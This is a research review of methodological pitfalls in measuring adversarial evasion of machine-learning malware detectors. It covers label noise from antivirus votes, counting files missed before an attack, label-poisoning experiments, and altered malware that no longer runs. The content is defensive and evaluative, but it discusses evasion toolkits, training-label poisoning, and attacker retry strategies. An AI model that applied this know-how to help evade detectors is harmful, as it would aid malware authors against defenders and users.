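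Chow and colleagues got a more mixed result. They rebuilt APIGraph and a second Android dataset, Transcendent, with different thresholds, keeping the number of malware apps per month the same. They repeated the sampling three times for each new threshold. The scores below summarise the F1-score of HCC, a neural-network detector, over the whole test period. Values without a margin of error are for the original datasets.

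| Dataset | 2 engines | 4 engines | 15 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.84 |
| APIGraph, last 18 months | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Transcendent | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |

On APIGraph, lowering the threshold from 15 to 4 made no significant difference over the full period, but lowering it to 2 did. On Transcendent, neither change made a significant difference. With only three samples per setting, though, a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. One month of Transcendent contains just 75 apps and distorts the average. Without that month, the score was 0.56 at a threshold of 15 and 0.49 at 4, but the 0.56 has a margin of 0.13.

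The choice of dataset affected the score much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 4, HCC scored 0.83 on APIGraph and 0.46 on Transcendent. One likely reason is that a detector can do well on APIGraph by learning where an app came from, since nearly all of the benign apps are from Google's store, while about 80% of the malware is from the VirusShare repository. Arp and colleagues found a similar artefact in other Android data.

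*LAMDA* also concludes that the threshold has little effect on detection, but its experiment varied the exact number of engines that flagged the malware, rather than the minimum number. Each version of the data combined all the benign apps with the malware flagged by exactly N engines, with N ranging from 4 to 13. A LightGBM detector scored an F1 of 0.85 with the 4-engine malware and 0.84 with the 13-engine malware, but only 0.69 with the 12-engine malware.

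If a detector's F1-score stays steady across these groups, the malware is probably easier to recognise in the smaller ones. Precision, and with it the F1-score, falls as malware becomes rarer, and the published counts show 44,979 apps with exactly 4 detections but only 12,433 with exactly 12.

The 58% loss in *LAMDA* is therefore compatible with the stable scores that Chow and colleagues found. The 58% is a share of the number of apps, which Chow and colleagues deliberately held fixed. A score changes only if the discarded apps differ from those that stay. The clearest difference is between apps with one detection and apps with several. Above 4 detections, the evidence for an effect on detection is weaker and depends on the detector and the dataset.

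Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 because it keeps the sample closest to the full population and because earlier work found it to be the lowest stable threshold. They didn't check how many of the extra apps are really malicious, so their results can't show whether the more representative sample is worth the additional label errors.

### Checking the votes against expert reports

A higher threshold requires more engines to agree, but they can still be wrong. To measure how often they are right, researchers need labels from another source, and the best available is reports by analysts who have reverse-engineered the malware.

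*AndroTruth* collected 276 such reports from 42 security companies and independent analysts. It kept an app only if a report named its malware family and gave a hash identifying the exact file. When reports disagreed about an app's family, it compared known aliases, dates and described behaviour, and dropped the app if this didn't resolve the disagreement. The dataset has 8,172 malware apps in 187 families.

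The engines did well at recognising that the apps were malicious. Only 37 of the apps (0.45%) had no detections and would have been labelled benign. A single engine is less reliable, since Kaspersky's missed 250 of them. Even the least-detected family averaged 13 detections, enough to pass every threshold mentioned so far except APIGraph's.

This test favours the engines, however. Many of the reports come from companies whose own products scan files on VirusTotal, and publication gives the other companies a chance to add signatures. The engines may do worse on malware that no analyst has written about.

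The engines are much less reliable at naming the family. AVClass2 and ClarAVy combine the engines' various names for a file into one. Among the apps each tool named, the name conflicted with the expert label for 42.5% with AVClass2 and 37.1% with ClarAVy. Both tools gave the same wrong family for 25% of the apps that both named. They often labelled the banking trojan Godfather as Cerberus, the older malware from which it descends.

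Training on these errors makes classifiers less accurate. Two family classifiers reached about 97% accuracy when trained on expert labels, but only about 60% when trained on ClarAVy's labels and tested against the experts'. A measure that checks only whether related apps end up in the same group fell far less, from 97% to between 86% and 87%, so much of the loss comes from how the families are named.

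*AndroTruth* also offers evidence on whether the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. In one test, the researchers replaced correct family names with wrong ones at ClarAVy's error rate. One classifier's accuracy was 88.1% when the replacements were random and 84.6% when they followed ClarAVy's typical confusions, and the average F1-score per family fell from 69% to 58%. This supports the suspicion that clustered antivirus errors do more harm than random ones, although the test concerned family names and ordinary accuracy, not evasion.

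MOTIF (Joyce et al., 2021) is a comparable collection for Windows. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes it as 3,095 programs in 454 families, with names taken from the threat reports of 14 companies and aliases merged. Larson and Leach's best classifier for these families was right 74% of the time. That is well below the result on *AndroTruth*, probably because the families they used average only about nine programs each.

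Expert reports are also imperfect. *AndroTruth* dropped four apps because their reports contradicted each other, including one that Kaspersky and IBM had assigned to families with no known connection.

A more serious limitation for studying evasion rates is that both collections contain only malware. They can show how often engines miss or misname malicious files, but not how often engines flag harmless files as malware, which is the labelling error most likely to distort those rates.

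### Contradictory and invented labels in image datasets

Larson and Leach audited ten datasets for image-based malware research. Researchers in this area turn a program into an image, usually by reading each byte as the brightness of a pixel, and then train an image classifier to recognise malware or its family. The audit was mainly about duplicates, but it also found several problems with labels.

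The ten classes in the Virus-MNIST dataset come from k-means, an algorithm that groups items by similarity, not from antivirus engines or analysts. When Larson and Leach ran k-means again on the raw bytes, they recovered 77% of the published labels. A classifier that scores well on Virus-MNIST has therefore mostly learned to reproduce the k-means clusters, and its accuracy is weak evidence that it can recognise malware families.

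MaleX contains more than a million Windows programs and takes its labels from two antivirus products, Avast and BitDefender. It lists 19 programs as both malicious and benign. Of its 100 malware families, 17 have generic names such as "Win32:Trojan-gen", and five appear twice under slightly different names.

The nineteen contradictions in a million programs aren't an estimate of the error rate, because comparing the two lists doesn't reveal programs with a single wrong label.

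Larson and Leach found a larger number of MaleX programs, 17,317 or about 1.7% of the total, in groups that share an identical image but include both malware and benign software. The labels may all be correct, because different programs can produce the same image. But a detector that uses only the image must misclassify some of the programs. An evasion rate calculated over all samples would include some of these errors, even though they occur before anyone alters the programs.

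The duplicates inflated accuracy. When Larson and Leach removed near-identical images from seven of the datasets and retrained a standard image classifier, its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of them. This drop measures the effect of duplication, not label errors, but duplication can also hide label errors. If two copies of a harmless program are both mislabelled as malware, and one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a detector that memorises the first is scored as correct when it flags the second.

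### What EMBER2024 does about labels

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) took several steps to reduce label errors in EMBER2024, the successor to the EMBER collection. They gathered 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Most are Windows programs, but the collection also includes Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs.

They retrieved each file's scan results within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan made at least 30 days after the file first appeared, and they ran that scan themselves if nobody else had. To label a file malicious, they required detections from at least five engines with no known business relationship, such as a shared licence or owner. They discarded files that met neither standard.

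The waiting period deals with malware that engines are slow to recognise, and the rule about related engines prevents one mistake from counting several times. Neither helps with malware that every engine still misses after a month, or with a harmless program that five unrelated engines flag for the same bad reason. Like other datasets, EMBER2024 leaves out greyware.

Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine flagged in the first round of scans but that met the standard for malware in the second. A dataset built from first-day scans would have labelled all of them benign. The researchers released these files as a separate "challenge" set, the first of its kind in a public malware benchmark.

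Their LightGBM detector performed worse on these files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a detector finds malware without raising false alarms, was 0.997 on the main test set and 0.572 on the challenge files combined with the same benign files. These two figures aren't comparable because malware makes up half of the main test set but only about 2% of the second mixture, and this measure falls as malware becomes rarer.

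A better comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the class mix. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malware file higher than a randomly chosen benign one. This was 0.997 on the main test set and 0.954 on the challenge set, so the detector ranked 0.3% of such pairs wrongly on the main set and 4.6% on the challenge set. Differences in file type don't explain the gap, since it was similar for 32-bit Windows programs alone. Malware that antivirus engines are slow to recognise therefore tends to be harder for a machine-learning detector that has never seen it.

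### What a strict threshold may do to evasion rates

A strict threshold reduces label errors by removing harmless programs that a few engines flagged by mistake. But engine counts alone can't distinguish these programs from real malware that most engines fail to recognise, so the threshold removes that malware too, which makes the test easier.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues took detectors trained with a threshold of 7 and ran them on greyware. The share of apps that DREBIN flagged rose steadily with the number of engines:

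| Engines that flagged the app | Share flagged by DREBIN |
|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 4.3% |
| 1 | 30.4% |
| 2 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 62.1% |
| 4 | 67.7% |
| 5 | 74.9% |
| 6 | 85.2% |
| 7 or more (malware) | 95.3% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much greyware is malicious. If DREBIN flagged malicious greyware as often as other malware, and harmless greyware as often as other benign apps, about 29% of the apps with one detection would be malware, 55% of those with two and 89% of those with six. Both assumptions are doubtful. Malware with few detections is probably harder to recognise, which would make the true shares higher, and harmless greyware may look more suspicious than ordinary apps, which would make them lower. Even so, a threshold of 7 probably discards a good deal of real malware.

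None of these studies compared evasion rates across thresholds, so what follows is inference. Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested obfuscation, in which malware authors disguise their code without changing what it does, but only with a threshold of 7. DREBIN caught 79% of malware disguised in several ways at once, down from 95% in the baseline test.

For a fixed detector, a strict vote threshold in the test data probably lowers the evasion rate. An app that DREBIN only just flags needs little change to evade it, and greyware probably includes more of these borderline cases. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of detected files with many votes and 40% of those with few. If files with few votes make up a quarter of all detected files, the overall evasion rate is 25%. A researcher who discarded the files with few votes would report 20%. Here the cleaner labels hide some of the detector's weakness,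 which counts against the suspicion that flawed labels inflate evasion rates.

As the worked example showed, removing label errors could raise or lower the evasion rate, depending on whether the mislabelled files are easier or harder to disguise than real malware. None of these studies measured whether greyware is usually easier or harder to disguise.

A strict threshold in the training data adds further uncertainty about the evasion rate. A detector trained without doubtful malware may be easier to fool with files that resemble it. But training on clearer examples produces fewer false alarms, as the comparison of thresholds showed. A researcher who holds every detector to the same false-positive rate can therefore make this one more sensitive, which makes it harder to evade.

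Testing the first of these effects would take little extra work. *LAMDA* includes the number of detections for each app, and EMBER2024 gives the share of engines that flagged each file. A researcher could train one detector, attack it once and report separate evasion rates for files with, say, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 or more detections. Because all three groups would share the same detector and attack, any difference would come from the files. The researcher should measure success by the detector's output and a check that the file still works, since labelling the altered files with antivirus engines would introduce the engines' errors a second time.

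Extending the test to greyware would be harder. Both datasets leave it out, so the researcher would have to collect apps with one to three detections from a source such as AndroZoo. An analyst would then have to examine a sample by hand, because an altered app that passes the detector is a successful evasion only if the original app was malicious.

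## A 2026 adversarial malware dataset: files missed before the attack, and mislabelled training files

A dataset from May 2026 shows how much an evasion rate can depend on whether it includes files the detector had already missed. David Košťál and Martin Jureček produced nearly 78,000 altered Windows malware files for *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* and recorded whether a detector flagged each file before and after the change. They then trained new detectors on some of the altered files, with correct and incorrect labels, and measured how the labels affected evasion.

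Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) assembled the original files, as they describe in *RawMal-TF*. One part of their collection has malware-type labels, such as worm or downloader, which ClarAVy had derived from antivirus results. The other part has malware-family labels, which they took from the file names. Those names look like antivirus detection names, so these labels probably came from an antivirus engine too.

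Bálik and colleagues labelled every file in both parts as malware and report no separate check that each one is malicious. They left more than 12 million files out of the type-labelled part because ClarAVy couldn't classify them reliably. Like a strict vote threshold, this probably removed some harmless files along with malware that is hard for engines to recognise.

### One attack, several evasion rates

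Košťál and Jureček ran six configurations of existing attack tools on the files and kept at most one altered version per file. They judged evasion with a decision-tree detector trained on the 2018 EMBER data. The table reconstructs the results from the paper's counts, with missing entries calculated by subtraction.

| | Family-labelled | Type-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
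| Originals flagged | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Originals missed | 25,857 | 9,123 |
| Altered files in the final dataset | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Flagged before, missed after | 18,441 | 23,239 |
| Missed before and after | 22,596 | 8,174 |
| Flagged before and after | 309 | 1,965 |
| Missed before, flagged after | 3,001 | 218 |

The paper gives slightly lower numbers of missed originals, 25,813 and 9,010, but only the numbers in the table agree with its other counts.

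These counts produce several rates, any of which a reader might take for "the" evasion rate:

| Rate | Family-labelled | Type-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Originals missed, out of all originals | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| Altered files missed, out of all altered files | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Newly missed files, out of all altered files | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| Newly missed files, out of those flagged before | 98.4% | 92.2% |

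The second row is useful to someone who downloads the dataset and wants to know how many of its files get past this detector. It is a poor measure of the attack, because an attack that changed nothing would score 58.0% or 26.6%. Of the altered family-labelled files that the detector missed, it had also missed 55% in their original form. The last row measures the attack's success against files that the detector recognised in their original form, and Košťál and Jureček report this rate in their abstract.

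The choice of rate also changes which part of the collection looks easier to disguise. The type-labelled files have the higher evasion rate when it is calculated over all altered files, but the family-labelled files do when it is calculated over only the detected ones.

A reader could not have calculated the last row from the overall rate and the detection rate before the attack alone. The conversion given at the start assumes that an attack never makes a detector flag a file it used to miss, but this happened 3,001 times in the family-labelled part, nearly always with the same tool. The conversion would give 82.3% for that part, far below the true 98.4%. For the type-labelled part, it would give 91.3%, close to the true 92.2%.

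### Why the detector missed so many originals

Most of the family-labelled originals that the older detector missed are probably real malware, not harmless files with wrong labels. The newer detector released with EMBER2024 flagged 97.6% of all the family-labelled originals, so it must have flagged at least 95% of those that the older one missed. The older detector was trained on 2018 data, so it probably doesn't recognise them. It also used a strict threshold, meant to keep false positives below 0.1%.

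The newer detector's results aren't independent evidence, because its training labels also came from antivirus votes. It may also have trained on some of the family-labelled files, which run to March 2025 and overlap in time with its training data. But if most of the missed files are malware, an outdated detector has inflated the overall evasion rate, just as mislabelled harmless files would.

Label errors can't explain much of the evasion rate among detected files, as with other near-total rates. Even if a tenth of the flagged family-labelled files were harmless and all of them evaded the detector after the change, the rate for the real malware would still be 98.2%.

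How Košťál and Jureček chose the altered files matters more. When several tools produced a version of the same file, they picked one mainly by its score from the 2018 detector, then used the same detector to measure the evasion rate. Three of the six configurations had also targeted that detector. The 98.4% is therefore the share of detected files for which at least one configuration succeeded, and every individual tool may have had a lower rate. Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still run, so the count may include broken ones.

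Other detectors did better. Košťál and Jureček report that the tools had little success against the EMBER2024 detector, and that most of the leading antivirus products resisted the altered files.

### What other studies leave out

Some studies calculate evasion rates without the malware that was missed before the attack, while others divide by all malware. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses the proportion of malware samples misclassified as benign, but its definition doesn't cover how the classifier classified them before the attack.

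Discarding missed files can leave each detector with a different test set. In a 2023 paper, Kozák and Jureček tested altered files on nine antivirus products and, for each product, discarded the originals it had already missed. Evasion rates for single tools ranged from 0.1% to 34.5%, and without a common set of files like the one Li and colleagues used, part of that range could come from differences in the malware.

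In the 2025 paper, Kozák and Jureček instead dropped files that a tool returned unchanged. The most common reason, they explain, was that the target had already misclassified the original. This rule removes many of the same files, but it can also remove files that a tool tried and failed to alter. Leaving out these failed attacks raises the evasion rate.

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. Its best attack succeeded in 69.9% of all attempts, or about 97% after excluding samples that the attack couldn't improve. This exclusion removes the attack's own failures, unlike leaving out files the detector had already missed. The two figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack could attempt a change on roughly 90% of samples, because that would put the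 second rate near 78%.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if it includes files that were missed before the attack. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) started with 93 malware files that their target detector had classified correctly and produced 38 altered files that evaded it. On average, VirusTotal's engines detected 82% of the original files and 58% of the altered ones. They missed 42% of the altered files, but they had already missed 18% of the originals. If no engine detected an altered file whose original it had missed, the evasion rate among originally detected files was about 29%.

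A study can avoid most of these ambiguities by publishing four counts of files, grouped by the detector's decisions before and after the attack. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### The effect of wrong training labels

For the second experiment, Košťál and Jureček trained new detectors using the same features and type of model as EMBER. They trained the baseline on unaltered malware and an equal number of benign files from the 2018 EMBER collection. They then added altered malware to the training data and tested the new detectors on altered files they had set aside.

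The added files made up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data. For each amount, Košťál and Jureček varied the share they labelled benign from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and removed other files to keep the classes balanced. This produced 99 detectors for each part of the collection.

On the family-labelled part, the baseline detector missed 26.1% of the altered test files. When altered files labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, the new detector missed 92.8%. That 0.5% is about 300 files, judging by the size of the collection. When all the added files were labelled correctly, the evasion rate fell below the baseline at almost every amount tested.

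Test-label errors can't account for this increase, because both detectors were tested on the same altered files with the same labels. Even if a tenth of those files were harmless, and the baseline flagged all of them while the second detector passed them all, they would explain only 10 of the 66.7 percentage points by which the rate rose. The other 56.7 points would represent real malware that the baseline caught and the second detector missed. The second detector is therefore weaker, at least against files altered in these ways.

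Including files missed before the attack in the evasion rate can't explain the increase either. The baseline caught 99.2% of unaltered malware in the ordinary test set, so there were probably few of them. The mere presence of altered files in the training data wasn't the cause either, since detectors trained on the same kind of file with correct labels were harder to evade.

The F1-score on unaltered files did not reveal the problem. It was 0.9960 both for the baseline and for the detector that missed 92.8% of the altered files. Kozák and Jureček also tested on unaltered files, which may explain why they found only small effects in 2025 when they added altered files to training data. At a contamination rate of 10%, their detectors caught between 59.6% and 63.8% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 62.4% without the added files.

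### How far the result extends

The same tools produced the altered files for training and testing. If every altered file in the training data is labelled benign, any trace a tool leaves becomes a nearly perfect sign of a benign file, whereas correct labels would make it a sign of malware. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise these traces, which would explain how so few files had such a large effect. Košťál and Jureček didn't test this explanation. Keeping one tool's files out of training and using them only for testing would show whether the weakness extends to changes the detector hasn't seen.

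The family-labelled baseline also generalised poorly. It caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type-labelled test set, while the type-labelled baseline caught 87.7% of the family-labelled malware. Košťál and Jureček attribute this to the small number of families and the many similar files. The age of the benign files may also have contributed. They are several years older than much of the family-labelled malware, so a detector could rely partly on signs of age to tell the two apart.

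The type-labelled detectors seem less sensitive to a few wrong labels. Once a fifth of the added files had the wrong label, evasion rose above the baseline on the family-labelled part but was still below it on the type-labelled part. However, 72.9% of the altered files already evaded the type-labelled baseline, which left less room for an increase. The results for this part may also be less reliable, because Košťál and Jureček ran the experiment before discovering that one tool had produced about 2,600 duplicate or unchanged files. The family-labelled part had only about 390 of these.

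Correct labels don't guarantee an improvement. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports that further training on a modest number of correctly labelled altered files made a neural network harder to evade, but adding more of these files raised the misclassification rate again, to as much as 79%.

Wrong training labels can also make detectors misclassify unaltered files. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, chose 30 malware and 30 harmless files that eight detectors classified correctly. For each file, they added up to 100 altered copies to the training data, with the wrong labels that a panel of 13 antivirus engines had given the copies. The retrained detectors misclassified the original files in 92.1% of cases on average, while their average F1-score fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

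Yang and colleagues describe this as needing only 0.06% of the training data per file, but the share for all 60 files was 3.7%. The effect was more specific than in the family-labelled experiment, because the detectors had trained on near-copies of the files they then misclassified.

### Would antivirus votes produce these wrong labels?

Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves. Their experiment shows what such labels do to a detector but doesn't measure how often they occur in real datasets.

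Whether altered malware enters the training data labelled as benign depends on how many engines a dataset uses. Yang and colleagues tested 13 engines separately and found that, on average, 91% of malware could be altered so that the engine classified it as benign. If a dataset took its labels from one such engine, most of these altered files could be labelled benign in the training data.

On VirusTotal, the alterations reduced the average number of detections for 30 malware files from 52.4 to 29.4. That average remains far above every malware threshold discussed in the previous section, so labelling by vote count would probably still mark most of these files as malware. Training a detector on them could then make it harder to evade.

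It was easier to get harmless files labelled as malware than the reverse. Altering 30 harmless files raised their average number of detections from 0 to 25.9, which exceeds even APIGraph's malware threshold of 15. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) treats labels from outside antivirus engines as beyond an attacker's control. The VirusTotal results contradict this for harmless files, but they don't show that an attacker can get a large panel of engines to label malware as benign.

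### When the same engines label and judge

Malware researchers often use antivirus engines both to label files and to decide whether an altered file has evaded detection, which can make an evasion rate circular.

In the extreme case, a researcher relabels an altered file with an engine's verdict, then uses that label to check whether the same engine missed any malware. The evasion rate is zero by definition, because every file the engine passes is labelled benign. To avoid this, the altered file has to keep the original file's label unless someone has shown that it no longer does harm.

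Keeping the original label can still make a corrected false positive look like an evasion. Suppose an engine wrongly flags a harmless installer, which therefore enters the dataset as malware. If someone alters the installer and the engine stops flagging it, the study counts an evasion even though the new verdict is correct.

Discarding files missed before the attack doesn't remove mislabelled harmless files if the engine being tested also supplied the labels. The engine flagged those files as malware when it labelled them, so they stay in the count unless its verdict has since changed. Using several engines for the labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because their mistakes aren't independent.

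The VirusTotal results of Eykholt and colleagues are partly circular in this way. Their malware came from the EMBER test set, whose labels were based on VirusTotal results, and VirusTotal's engines then judged the altered versions. Some of the apparent evasions could be harmless files that the engines first flagged by mistake and stopped flagging after the alteration, but the results give no indication of how many.

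Košťál and Jureček mostly avoid the problem. They scanned files with VirusTotal but published those results only as additional information. They used a separate detector to determine whether each file had evaded detection, and every altered file kept its malware label for that test. In the training experiment, they controlled the share of wrong labels, and the results came from the retrained detectors.

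The 2018 detector also learned from labels based on VirusTotal results, so it may have learned some of the engines' false alarms. Some of the reported evasions could then be corrections of those false alarms. An analyst could estimate how often this happens by checking how many files are malicious in a random sample of the 18,441 family-labelled and 23,239 type-labelled originals behind the reported evasions.

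## Modified malware that no longer works but still counts as evasion

An altered malware file keeps its "malicious" label even if the alteration broke the program, so a study that doesn't check whether altered files still work may count some broken ones as evasions. Attacks on network data can have a similar problem when an altered record describes traffic that no network could carry.

### What the early checks found

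Few early studies checked whether the altered malware still worked. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists 19 earlier papers on attacks against Windows malware detectors and marks only two as having verified this. Of the other 17, five changed only features and so had no programs to test, while 12 altered real files.

One of those 12 did include a small check. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the gym-malware toolkit, reports that only eight of ten evasive files worked properly in a virtual machine, although the researchers had chosen only types of change that they expected to keep the files working. They suspected the software library that rewrites the files, because malware often breaks the rules of the Windows file format, sometimes on purpose, and the library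 can't always handle that. With only ten files tested, the true share that still worked could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Song and colleagues ran a larger test of the same toolkit, gym-malware. They took 50 malware files, applied seven types of change one at a time, and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Only 93 of 253 altered files (37%) still behaved like their originals. With their own toolkit, the same types of change preserved behavior in 217 of 225 files (96%), so most of the failures came from how gym-malware rewrote the files. They describe 63% as the failure rate for every type of change except the safest, but it is the average over all seven. Without the safest type, the failure rate was 77%.

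*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) retested both toolkits on 100 harmless Windows programs. The table compares the share of files that still worked in this study with the share in the earlier study on malware, averaged over the seven types of change that both tested.

| Toolkit | Malware (2020 test) | Harmless programs (2023 test) |
|---|---|---|
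| gym-malware | 37% | 57% |
| MAB-Malware | 96% | 95% |

With one type of change, gym-malware left 23% of the malware files working, compared with 89% of the harmless programs. Differences in behavior between runs, which might make working malware look broken, can't explain much of the gap, because 96% of the malware files altered with MAB-Malware passed the same test. A more likely reason is that the library handles irregular files poorly, although the two studies also used different criteria. Testing a toolkit only on harmless programs may therefore underestimate how often it breaks malware.

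The 37% is also far below the eight out of ten that Anderson and colleagues found. Most of the Anderson group's evasive files probably came from a type of change that Song and colleagues didn't test, which left 73 of the 100 harmless programs working. Running properly is also a looser requirement than matching the original's behaviour.

The most extreme figure comes from *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which excluded more than 90% of its original dataset as non-functional after altering the malware files and comparing VirusTotal's behaviour reports from before and after. On the remaining files, about 6,300, the attack evaded MalConv at an average rate of 73%, counting only files that both evaded the detector and still worked.

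The results don't distinguish files the attack broke from files that never worked. If the attack broke all of the excluded files, its evasion rate over the whole dataset would be below about 7%. The same general type of change left 46 of 48 malware files working in the test by Song and colleagues, so it is more likely that most of the excluded files already did nothing before the attack. In that case, the dataset contained a great many files labelled as malware that showed no working behaviour to begin with.

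### How researchers test whether a file still works

No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers run both in a sandbox and compare records of what they do. The records usually list API calls, which are a program's requests to Windows, such as to open a file or contact a server. One run of each version isn't enough, because the same malware can make different calls each time. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the state of the machine and network, the timing of parallel tasks, and waiting periods or random choices that malware writers build in.

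Digregorio and colleagues attack detectors that analyse a program's behaviour instead of its file. Broken files are especially misleading when testing these detectors, because a program that crashes early leaves little suspicious behaviour to detect. The researchers ran each original and each altered file five times. They kept the API calls that appeared in every active run of the original, and accepted the altered file if each of those calls appeared in at least one of its runs. By this test, 89% of the altered files kept their function.

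Digregorio and colleagues call the 89% a lower bound because natural variation may have made some working files fail the test. But the test can also pass a broken file. If the original stops early in one run, few calls will be common to all its runs, and a badly damaged copy may still make those few. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 89%.

The test in *PhantomCall* also accounts for the order of the calls. The researchers counted how many calls they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one record into the other, then divided by the length of the longer record. They ran each original twice and each altered file once. An altered file passed if it differed from its original by less than a threshold shared by all files, the 99.5th percentile of the differences between two runs of the same original. Each test had at most 300 files, so the one or two originals that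 varied most between runs determined the threshold for all of them. A program that normally behaves the same way every time could therefore lose part of its function and still pass.

Some malware stays idle when it detects a sandbox, or waits for a person to click something. If both the original and the altered copy do nothing, the comparison finds no difference, and a broken copy passes as working. The *PhantomCall* test makes this less likely by including a file only if its original made at least 20 API calls in both runs. The researchers set this minimum for another reason: in a short record, a few different calls can push a working file over the threshold.

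They also counted an altered copy as a failure if it made fewer than 20 calls. Each copy was run only once, so a working copy can fail because it happened to be idle during that run. If a program stays idle at random in one run out of ten, a tenth of its working copies will fail. Of the 147 files that failed, 83 had made fewer than 20 calls, and some of those may have been idle rather than broken.

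Kozák and colleagues used harmless programs to avoid malware that stays idle. They ran each version three times and compared API calls, processes and known behaviour patterns, requiring 95% agreement for a match. They say an altered file passes if two of these three features match, but their printed procedure is more lenient. It adds up matches across all three runs, so a file could pass if a single feature matched in two of them. They also tested one change at a time, whereas an evasive file may contain several.

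A more direct check is to look for the harm. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files and ran them on machines with antivirus products installed. With one product, all 30 encrypted the user's files and displayed a ransom demand, so they still worked. The other products and the online version of the first blocked them. This check is convincing, but it only suits malware whose harm is easy to see.

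### Correcting the evasion rate

To correct an evasion rate for broken files, a researcher multiplies it by the preservation rate among the evasive files. The rate among all altered files may differ, because larger changes may be more likely both to fool a detector and to break a program. Suppose an attack alters 100 detected files, of which 50 evade the detector and 80 still work. The corrected evasion rate is 30% if all 20 broken files are among the evasive ones, and 50% if none are. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%, which is right only if breakage is unrelated to evasion. The 89% preservation rate that Digregorio and colleagues report isn't specific to evasive files, so researchers can't use it for this correction.

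The figures from Anderson and colleagues allow a rough correction for evasive files that no longer work. In one collection, their attack evaded the detector with 24% of the files originally detected. Eight of the ten evasive files they ran still worked, which gives a corrected rate of 19%. Because they ran only ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 23%.

*PhantomCall* provides much better data, reporting separate preservation rates for the evasive files from six tests. The researchers attacked MalConv and two detectors that analyse how a program's functions call one another, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, setting each detector to two false-positive rates. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the attack, and the corrected rates assume that each version preserved the malware's function equally often.

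| Detector | False-positive rate | Evasion rate over detected files | Evasive files that still work | Corrected evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 86.3% | 86% |
| MalConv | 1% | 98.3–99.5% | 87.0% | 86–87% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 95.3–96.8% | 90.0% | 86–87% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 94.3–96.9% | 93.0% | 88–90% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 88.6–97.4% | 93.7% | 83–91% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 64.5–85.0% | 96.9% | 63–82% |

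The correction lowers the rates by 2 to 14 percentage points, so broken files don't account for most of the attack's success. But they can affect comparisons between detectors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MalConv appears easier to evade than MalGraph before the correction and harder to evade after it, although the corrected difference is small enough to be due to chance.

These corrected rates also assume that the untested files broke as often as the tested ones. Against MalConv at the 0.1% setting, all 559 files evaded detection, but only 211 had originals active enough for the test. Of those, 182 passed, which gives the corrected rate of 86%. The rate would be 33% if none of the other 348 files worked and 95% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how uncertain the 86% figure is.

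### Attackers can discard broken files

The corrected rate may understate the threat, because an attacker who finds that a file is broken can try again. Song and colleagues' attack does this by returning the original file to the queue when its evasive version fails the behaviour check. They report evasion rates of 74% against a detector trained on EMBER and 98% against MalConv, although they don't mention the check when they define the rate.

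Anderson and colleagues describe an attack using PDF malware in which Xu and colleagues compared the files' behaviour in a sandbox while searching for evasive versions. Xu and colleagues found nearly 17,000 evasive versions of 500 originals and reached an evasion rate of 100% against two detectors. Checking that modified malware still works therefore doesn't have to make an attack less successful.

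Failures are often not independent, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than independent attempts would. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of leaving a program working, five attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one working file. In *PhantomCall*, the main cause of failure against MalConv and MalGraph was that some programs read data from a fixed position in their own file, and the alteration had moved the data. Another attempt with the same method would probably break these programs again. With gym-malware, three different types of change each left exactly 11 of 47 malware files working, which suggests that mostly the same files failed each time. More attempts may therefore not be enough, and an attacker may need a different tool or a different program.

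A broken file can also reveal a real weakness in the detector. A detector that never runs the file can't test whether it works, so if an attacker can make the same change without breaking the program, the detector will probably miss the working version too. This seems possible fairly often, since Song and colleagues made the same types of change as gym-malware and broke far fewer files.

The most useful figure for a persistent attacker is the share of original files for which the search found at least one version that both works and evades detection, together with the number of attempts. Measuring this on a large dataset takes a lot of computing time. Digregorio and colleagues allowed up to 300 seconds per run, so five runs of the original and five of the altered version could take 50 minutes per file, though an attacker who needs only one working file can easily spend that long.

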